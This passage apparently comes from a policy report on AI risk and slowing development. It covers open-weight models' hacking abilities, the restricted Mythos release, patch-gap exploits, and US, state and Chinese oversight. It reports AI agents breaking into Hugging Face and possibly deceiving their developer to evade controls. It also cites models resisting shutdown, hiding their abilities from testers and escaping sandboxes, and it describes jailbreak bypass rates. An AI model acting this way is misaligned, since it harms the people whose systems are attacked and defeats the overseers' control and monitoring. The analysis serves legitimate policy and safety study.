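| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |

The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But private testers who run Chinese models through outside providers may get a degraded version, which would make the gap look too big. AISI also thinks its own tests slightly underestimate open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

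A gap can also close more suddenly than averages suggest. In July 2026, the British and American governments tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model at hacking, on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. It didn't gain full control through any of them, while the leading American models did so through 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.3 came out the next month. Anthropic ran it on the same benchmark, and Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that it produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts. Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview had produced 56.

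GLM-5.3 hadn't caught up with the newest American models. The security firm Irregular found that it completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. For misuse, though, the comparison with Mythos is more worrying, because Anthropic had thought Mythos too dangerous to release in April.

### What defenders gained from holding back Mythos

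Anthropic kept Mythos from the general public until June. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and security researchers access to a preview version. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Willison (2026) thought the restriction was justified because the software industry needed time to prepare. By then Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

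The partners then found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic also used the time to test anti-hacking safeguards on less capable public models, VPN Central reports in *Anthropic prepares broader Claude Mythos release after Project Glasswing security push*.

Outside defenders had between four and five months with Mythos before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, a comparable model that anyone could download, in August. Z.ai had delayed the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, but Fasano and colleagues could get past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

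Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, benefited greatly from early access to Mythos. It fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined (roughly 420), according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mythos was only part of the cause. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase partly to better techniques for directing the models and filtering out false reports.

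Evidence from other partners is less precise. TheWhiteBox's *China's first frontier model* says Palo Alto Networks, a security company, used frontier models to do the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) in under three weeks. The newsletter also reports that Epoch AI found a large rise in publicly recorded serious flaws at 21 organisations after the Mythos preview. Epoch warned that some of the rise may come from Glasswing's extra spending and access rather than from a better model.

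Nobody can say how many attacks this prevented, because a flaw fixed before anyone exploits it leaves no victims to count. The episode is also weak evidence about slowing development, because Anthropic only delayed a release.

### Finding flaws faster than people can repair them

After someone finds a software flaw, people still have to confirm it, tell the developer, write a fix and get users to install it. When Anthropic published its technical account of Mythos, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1 percent of the flaws Mythos had found, according to Mostly Serious, a website that covers AI. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* accordingly describes a shift in the company's support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the fixes into use.

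A published patch can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. They can exploit the flaw until users receive the update, a period called the patch gap. Turning a patch into an attack used to take scarce expertise. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model produced eight working attacks from them without human help. It also turned eight of 21 patches to the core of Windows into working attacks, although it couldn't see the source code.

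By the autumn an open-weight model could do this too. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which GLM-5.3 attacked the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The researchers gave it only what was public when each version came out, including fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. It succeeded on all six within the 48 hours allowed for each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. An attacker could have stolen a user's files and saved passwords just by getting the user to open a web page.

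Each attack cost about $1,000 in compute, but the researchers had first spent more than $100,000 on setup and testing. A similar sum spent on Chrome produced no successful attack. The attacks on recent Firefox versions also needed another flaw that nobody had published, which Ament and colleagues reported to Mozilla. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October.

Mozilla was one of the best-prepared defenders, yet its browser was still exposed. A longer window would have let it fix more old flaws, but each new fix opens another patch gap, and shipping updates faster helps more with that problem. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, which is still much slower than GLM-5.3's 12 hours, so the researchers also suggest keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship.

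### Models already in circulation

A slowdown would not remove the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded. AISI calls the risk from releasing an open-weight model irreversible, because the developer can no longer monitor how people use it, ban users or withdraw it. Users can also remove its safeguards. Anthropic's researchers altered GLM-5.3 so that it refused fewer dangerous requests but could still do most of its normal work.

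These models are cheap to run. In a test that Kumari describes, researchers gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about two known flaws, one in Chrome. The model combined the flaws into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40. AISI estimated that a long simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

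People can also find better ways to use a model long after its release. Mozilla's engineers improved their results partly by refining their technique, and criminals can presumably do the same. During a pause, the danger from existing models may therefore rise until defenders catch up.

Finding out how much misuse is happening is much harder. The attempts that Anthropic reported blocking in September involved its own models, and the company can't see what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that models people can run locally have made it impossible to detect misuse for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. That is probably too strong, since police can still notice purchases or catch a careless suspect, but reports from AI companies will miss a lot of misuse.

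Defenders also benefit from open models. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated and says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

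Developers can make later releases less dangerous without slowing other AI progress. In October, Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the training of its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0 percent on the company's own test of hacking ability, against 90.5 percent for a similar version trained without such precautions, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The filtered model still beat its predecessor, so the filtering reduced the gain in hacking ability but didn't eliminate it.

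### Toner's case for adapting

Most attempts to control misuse try to keep dangerous models away from dangerous people. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that this can't work for long. She was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted governments to track advanced chips, companies to secure the parameters of dangerous models, and developers to build in safeguards, so that terrorists would never get access.

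Toner accepts that terrorists might use AI to kill thousands or millions of people. But she argues that a given capability keeps getting cheaper after somebody first achieves it. A model good enough to help a novice attack a power grid costs less each year, even though the best model may cost more. She thinks a capability that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that this took a year or less.

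She imagines what would have happened if people had needed less and less uranium to make a nuclear bomb. Inspectors would eventually have had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI misuse would have to become similarly intrusive, and would become less and less effective. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that nuclear controls have required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though enriched uranium is a real physical bottleneck.

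Toner would instead use the defenders' window, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare for a capability that will spread anyway. For instance, governments could help power and water companies rework their security and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged more such work to complement controls on AI itself, and Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar case for resilience.

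She sees two ways to widen the buffer. The first is to delay releases. Companies can keep new frontier models private for a while, and open-weight developers can wait before releasing equivalents. The second is for researchers to forecast better, so that preparation starts before the capability exists. In the example at the beginning of this section, a reliable warning in month 6 would give defenders 12 months to prepare instead of six, without slowing anyone down.

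Her argument doesn't rule out a slowdown. She says it doesn't apply to loss of control, and she thinks limits on chip exports may make sense for frontier AI, where developers need enormous clusters. She also admits that adaptation may fail if AI advances very fast and several new threats arrive within a few years.

Suppose society needs 18 months to adapt to each new dangerous capability. Defenders are always working on three at once if a new one arrives every six months, but only one or two if it arrives every 12 months. A slowdown could therefore reduce misuse even if the window for each capability stayed the same length, but only if open-weight developers slowed down too.

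### Why biology may be different

Adaptation works relatively well for software because a company can write one repair and send it to millions of machines. A vaccine takes time to develop, test and manufacture, and then each person has to receive it separately. A new virus could spread widely in the meantime. Attackers might therefore keep an advantage in biology even after years of preparation. This is a good reason to put more effort into delaying access than Toner's general argument suggests.

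Defenders also have some advantages. An attacker needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and a downloaded model supplies none of the materials. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop an attacker whatever model they had used. She also suggests better disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment, and vaccines or drugs that work against many viruses at once. She stresses that she isn't an expert and offers these only as a sketch. Such measures would also help against natural pandemics, so they are worth having even if AI helps attackers very little.

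Researchers measure that help with uplift trials. They give one group access to an AI model and another only ordinary sources, such as the internet. The uplift is the difference in how well the two groups do on the same safe tasks. A trial that tests only written plans can overstate the danger if people with good plans still fail in the laboratory. A trial can also understate the danger, because the participants may be less skilled or determined than a real attacker, and newer models may be released before the results are published.

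OpenAI concluded from several biology tests in 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner thought this forecast was clear enough to justify preparing at once. But it doesn't measure how much more likely an attack had become. Neither do the hacking tests, since AISI warns against drawing conclusions from them about other capabilities.

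If open-weight biology models trail the frontier by about four months, as open-weight models in general do, defenders would have far too little time to develop and distribute a new vaccine between the first dangerous closed model and its open-weight equivalent, so they would need to start years earlier. Slowing only the American companies would help if open-weight developers couldn't reach the same level alone. An agreement by those developers to leave dangerous biology out of their training data might do more, and would be much less disruptive than slowing all of AI.

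## How the United States government assesses AI risk

To start or verify a slowdown, a government has to know what the newest models can do, how companies use them before release, and what has gone wrong. American officials learn most of this from the companies, which mostly share it voluntarily. No federal AI law requires a developer to report that it is training a more dangerous model, or that its agents have broken into someone else's computers.

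### The duty that ended in 2025

The executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which President Biden signed that October, briefly required companies to report to the federal government on large AI models and computing clusters. It relied on a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Companies that were training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

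The reporting duty covered planned training, so officials could have compared a public promise like Anthropic's to delay its next pretraining run with what the company had told the Commerce Department. But the threshold is outdated. By Kaplan's account, most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 fall below it, so the company could have omitted them from its reports.

### Testing by consent

The main federal body for testing AI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until its name changed to match the administration's new name for AI.

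Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with the center in August 2024, and the center later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI signed in May 2026. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide a version with its safeguards weakened or removed, so testers can find out what the model is able to do, including what the safeguards would normally block. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and some testing can take place in classified settings.

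Tests like these are good evidence about misuse, which depends heavily on what a model can do, but weaker evidence about loss of control, which also depends on training and monitoring. The Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier companies.

The center can test open-weight Chinese models without anyone's consent by downloading them. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and the American models did better overall. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times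 as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. According to NIST, the center evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

This work gives the US government a fair idea of how far China's published models trail American ones. It can't measure models that Chinese companies have built but not released, so it can't confirm Trump's claim that America leads by a lot.

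In June 2026 the center largely stopped publishing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told the center to pause public reports while they carried out a new executive order. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials asking them to let the center publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In August the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) complained that the center refused to publish its findings on content manipulation by Chinese AI. Some results still became public, including those of the joint British and American test of Kimi K3.

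Officials may know just as much when the government publishes less about its AI tests. But outside scientists can't check unpublished tests for mistakes, and the White House can ignore unpublished findings it dislikes with little political backlash.

The center is also short of money and leadership. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story in La Nación. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. Bennet (2026) describes Fall's departure as a resignation in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, while Khanna cites reports that the White House forced him out.

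Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. Because the center no longer publishes its reports, outsiders would struggle to tell whether anyone had softened the findings.

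### A review with secret rules

The executive order behind the pause was a response to Anthropic's Mythos. Trump had begun his term by telling officials to end Biden's rules on advanced models, so any federal review was a change of course. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets out a voluntary process.

1. Agencies develop a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American military networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
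2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on counts.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose together which of those partners get early access.

An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, and David Sacks called the cut to 30 "a game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases. He also understood the order to cover only models with a real jump in hacking ability, such as Mythos, not each new version of an existing model (CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*). On that reading, the government could miss a dangerous advance that arrived in several small steps.

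The administration completed the detailed framework in August but hasn't published it. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that only participating companies can read it, and names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that some tests must stay classified but argues that the thresholds need not be. Export rules have long listed the encryption strength or chip performance that triggers a review, so companies can work out their obligations while the government keeps its methods secret. She also wants models to be cleared automatically when the review period ends, unless officials name a legal power to restrict them and give their reasons.

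The classified test covers only hacking, so nothing in the order requires anyone to check for biological risks or for signs that a model hides its aims. The review can also come late. If a company finishes training a model on 1 March, starts using it for its own research on 15 March, and plans to share it with partners on 1 June, the government may first see it on 2 May. By then the company will have been using the model to help build its successor for almost seven weeks.

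#### The June shutdown

The US government can act forcefully on very little information. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the company had to withdraw them from the public. The shutdown lasted 19 days, by De Mooy's count. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the apparent trigger was a tip from Amazon about a way around the safeguards, rather than a formal test or agreed threshold.

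The legal basis also looked weak. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog concludes that officials probably could not have put the models on the list of controlled goods instead. Biden's officials had written an entry for model parameters, but in May 2025 Trump's Commerce Department cancelled the rule that contained it.

OpenAI agreed to hold back GPT-5.6 two weeks after the shutdown began. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that no company would now regard the review as voluntary. The shutdown probably makes companies more willing to submit their models for review, but it may also make them more careful about what they volunteer, since a frank warning could cost them weeks of sales.

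#### What intelligence agencies look for

In their yearly threat assessment to Congress, the intelligence agencies have treated AI mainly as something that rivals want and use. In the March 2025 edition, they judged that China almost certainly has a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030, and that its military probably plans to use language models for deception and to support network attacks. These judgments help show which country is ahead, but they are of little use for deciding whether an American company is about to lose control of its own model.

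The NSA's new role brings the agencies closer to addressing that question, but only on hacking. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of 5 June also directs the heads of several defence and intelligence bodies to work with companies on securing data centres and advanced AI, possibly through joint testing.

### The White House accord

After the summer's break-ins by AI agents, Trump brought the industry's leaders to the White House on 29 September. He signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that each company should set up.

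1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training as well as deployment. It looks at cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that models don't break into systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
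4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and make sure the company acts on them.

This is broader than the June order in that it covers alignment and begins during training. But the reports go to the company's own board, and the accord doesn't oblige the company to send them to the government or publish them. The accord also contains no penalties and doesn't say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit (2026) points out. If a company picks and pays its own auditor, the auditor has some reason to go easy on it.

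On 3 December the administration and the companies agreed on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. (SpaceX, which now owns xAI, attended in its place.)

| Deadline | What the companies should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed the internal team, hired the outside auditor, and announced a process for putting the internal controls in place |
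| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum standards for internal controls in place; the companies also aim to have held a first board committee meeting to review compliance |

Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but not judge the minimum standards unless the companies publish them. At the same meeting, officials and companies repeated the government's view that recent AI discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That may well be right, but the White House statement did not include the analysis behind it.

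Trump has also asked for a broader assessment from an interagency Super Intelligence Force, which he announced on 4 October. It is due to report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027 (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)).

### What the states require

States have gone further than Congress in requiring companies to report AI risks and incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and places the heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. All developers covered by the law must report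 a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers above the same revenue threshold to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) from the payments news site The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, starts at about the same time. From 2028 it will also require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, giving auditors a statutory basis they lack under the White House accord. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

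In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI noticed its agents' renewed activity on 19 July, so a 72-hour reporting deadline would have expired on 22 July and California's on 3 August. Either is fast enough for a government that wants to respond to an incident. But the agents had broken in about a week before OpenAI noticed, and a reporting deadline doesn't help when a company hasn't detected the incident.

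The attack might not have counted as a critical incident anyway. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The company might still have had to report the attack if it concluded that its agents had deceived it to get around its controls in a way that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. Lawyers could argue either way about whether that condition was met. Kaplan's figures also leave it unclear whether the law applies, because it may not cover models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

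California keeps the incident reports confidential, so the public can't tell how many companies have filed. The emergency office has to publish anonymised yearly summaries from January 2027. It may pass the reports to federal officials but doesn't have to, so the federal government could learn of a serious incident later than the state does, or not at all.

### Bills in Congress

Several bills would give the federal government more information. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft, combines transparency rules with independent audits and security testing. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident. The Center for American Progress calls two others, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, early attempts to deal with some of the risks and the limits on presidential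 power.

Federal law could also leave governments with less information about AI risk. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan draft bill from June that would temporarily override certain state AI laws. If Congress set aside state reporting requirements before creating equally strong federal ones, officials would lose the only regular reports that companies now have to make.

### Self-policing and its critics

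Trump praises the accord as "tremendous self-policing" and calls it morally binding. His administration argues that heavy regulation would stifle an industry in which America leads. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), warns that companies may use safety fears to lobby for rules that shut out competitors. The companies know their own systems better than officials do, and can change a control within days when a model behaves unexpectedly. The accord states that turning the four layers into law may eventually make sense, so the administration can present the accord as a trial.

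The administration relies on legal powers as well as goodwill. Ferguson has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers. In *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), Baker Botts expects the agency to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. This is the strongest legal power any federal body is now using to find out what happened, although it works after the event.

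Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called Trump unserious about the risks. The Associated Press contrasts AI with cars, which federal researchers crash-test before publishing the results and setting national standards. Even Amodei, who signed the accord, called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that, on the day the companies signed, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An independent board committee might have taken those warnings more seriously if it had received them.

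Other critics worry more about secret power than about weak oversight. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, points out that officials who choose the "trusted partners" could give one political party early access to a powerful model and refuse it to the other. The Center proposes letting the president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional veto. This proposal addresses the administration's fear of a permanent licensing system better than the present arrangement does, because a company could see the rule and challenge the decision, whereas in June Anthropic lost its two models under export rules written for other purposes.

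### Could Washington tell?

Officials might need these channels to notice when a slowdown has become necessary and to check whether a company that promised to slow down is doing so.

| Channel | Basis | Sign that a slowdown is needed | Sign that a promised one is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI's tests | Consent | A jump in dangerous abilities, usually seen before release | None, unless the company also shares its training plans |
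| NSA-led review | Consent | A jump in hacking ability, up to 30 days before partners get the model | None |
| White House accord | Consent | Whatever a company chooses to pass on from its auditor | Whatever a company chooses to pass on |
| FTC investigation | Law | Evidence of past failures or ignored warnings | Possibly, if a company deceived the public about slowing down |
| State reports | Law | Serious incidents and, in California, risks from internal use | Very little |

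The US government would have a reasonable chance of noticing that a new model was much better at hacking. It did so with Mythos, although Anthropic had announced the danger itself. It would have a much lower chance of noticing that AI research was speeding up inside a company, or that a model had begun to evade its monitors, because these happen before the federal tests begin. A company that saw such signs could tell officials, and some probably would, but companies with more to hide would have less reason to do so.

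Checking whether a company has kept a promise to slow down is even harder. Officials would need to know when each large training run began, how the company divided its compute, and which models its researchers were using. The 2023 order would have provided part of the information about when training runs began, and nothing has replaced it. METR's staff can see much of this information at Anthropic, but only at the company's invitation, and no federal agency has a standing right to their full findings.

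## How the Chinese government assesses AI risk

Chinese officials can test a chatbot before its public release and delay the launch until they are satisfied. American officials mostly have to ask for access. But China set up its system to control what chatbots tell people, above all about politics, and the tests cover very little of what worries Amodei or Kokotajlo.

### How a company gets approval

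Since 2023, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has required companies to assess and file any generative AI service that has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice, this covers nearly every public chatbot and image generator. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise worked out the procedure from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024.

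1. The company usually registers its algorithm first, which is largely a formality.
2. It tests the model itself and submits a safety self-assessment, the service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It opens test accounts for the provincial cyberspace office. Officials, or outside firms working for them, then question the model.
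4. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds.
5. The central CAC also reviews the filing, and the authorities publish the names of services they accept.

Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website, estimates that the whole process takes three to six months. A company that builds a product on someone else's approved model needs only a simpler registration with its local office.

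Specialists have disagreed about whether this is a registration or a licence. The legal scholar Angela Zhang described it as mere registration. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thought regulators treated it more like a licence because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied. The lawyers' accounts mostly support Sheehan. A company can't formally fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again, and the government publishes only the successes. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many models officials have held back, or why.

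The authorities had accepted 988 full filings by 30 June 2026, according to AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*. The total was 796 four months earlier, according to Digital Policy Alert. That is an increase of about 48 a month, which probably leaves little time to study any one model in depth. In 2024, a lawyer told Bit Wise that the regulator was struggling to keep up and might reserve thorough review for riskier models.

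### What the tests look for

The pass marks come from *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It took effect in November 2025 and is formally a recommended standard, but its stated purposes include supporting the filing system. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

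The standard lists 31 risks, and companies need a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers them all.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, promoting terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copying protected work, revealing trade secrets | 20 |
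| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breaches of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
| Poor answers in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless medical or financial information | 20 |

At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be free of all 31. Companies also run two refusal tests, each on a sample of 300 questions, according to a second page from Tech Jacks Solutions. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of the legitimate ones. The legitimate questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid those subjects.

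The 31 risks do not explicitly include help with hacking or biological weapons, although officials could use a catch-all for other illegal content. The 90 percent pass mark would also be far too low for these risks, because a model that explained how to make a dangerous virus one time in ten could still pass. The tests cover what a model writes, not damaging actions like those OpenAI's agents took at Hugging Face.

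Some requirements go beyond content. Companies must check their models for hidden backdoors, watch for malicious inputs and do a new assessment after an important update, though they carry out that assessment themselves. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, thinks it is unclear whether the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they replace their models.

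### Official concern about loss of control

Other Chinese documents give more weight to loss of control. The national standards committee for cybersecurity (TC260) publishes an AI Safety Governance Framework each September under the CAC's guidance. It is a non-binding list of risks and recommended measures.

The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes how the committee's assessment changed between 2024 and 2025. In the 2024 edition, the committee wrote that it couldn't rule out a future AI that obtained resources, copied itself, became self-aware and competed with humans for control. In the 2025 edition (version 2.0), it added a sudden leap in intelligence to that scenario and made preventing loss of control one of the document's principles. It also warned that extremists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical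 weapons.

Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's first essay. The timing was probably a coincidence, because it was launched at the opening of an annual cybersecurity week, according to the official notice from the Xinhua news agency (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026).

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes much of what had been hypothetical as already happening. The committee writes that AI shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of that improvement exceed their ability to predict and control it. It reports models that resisted being shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of test environments and into real systems to improve their scores. It also distinguishes criminals who use AI for hacking from AI agents that start an attack on their own while pursuing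 a legitimate task.

The committee cites industry reports as the source for these cases, and the last case closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face. Chinese officials, like everyone else, therefore seem to have learned about some of the most serious failures from what foreign companies chose to publish.

Some official statements describe biological risk in milder terms. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, listed five AI security challenges. According to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*, Wang said AI had made it easier to enter fields such as biology and genetics, which might lead to more breaches of research ethics. This warning falls well short of planning for an engineered pandemic. Wang was more direct about frontier models that had escaped their sandboxes and entered outside systems.

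Specific rules are following more slowly. In May 2026 the CAC, the planning agency and the industry ministry issued guidelines on AI agents. Under these guidelines, developers should be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that officials are also drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of agents. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore, says it would be the first such standard in the world.

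The largest change may come from the planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission. On 3 November it promised to speed up a comprehensive AI law and to set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to *中国加强AI就业替代风险预警* in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý* describes rules that would cover development through operation, as well as computing power. Companies now start filing when they want to launch a service, so the government could learn far more under a law that also covered training. The agency also promised transition periods, and sandboxes where companies can experiment and make mistakes, so the early requirements may be light.

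### Incident reports and tests for dangerous abilities

China's general rules for reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report a serious incident and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. These deadlines are far shorter than those in New York and California. But the Chinese rules deal with damage to networks and data, and it is unclear whether a company would have to report an AI agent that escaped during a test and harmed nobody.

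At the November briefing, the planning agency's Wang Ruomeng said that AI developers and operators must disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. This could fill the gap if the new law defines what counts as an incident and specifies who must be told. Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel between their governments for incidents that matter abroad, according to SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화*.

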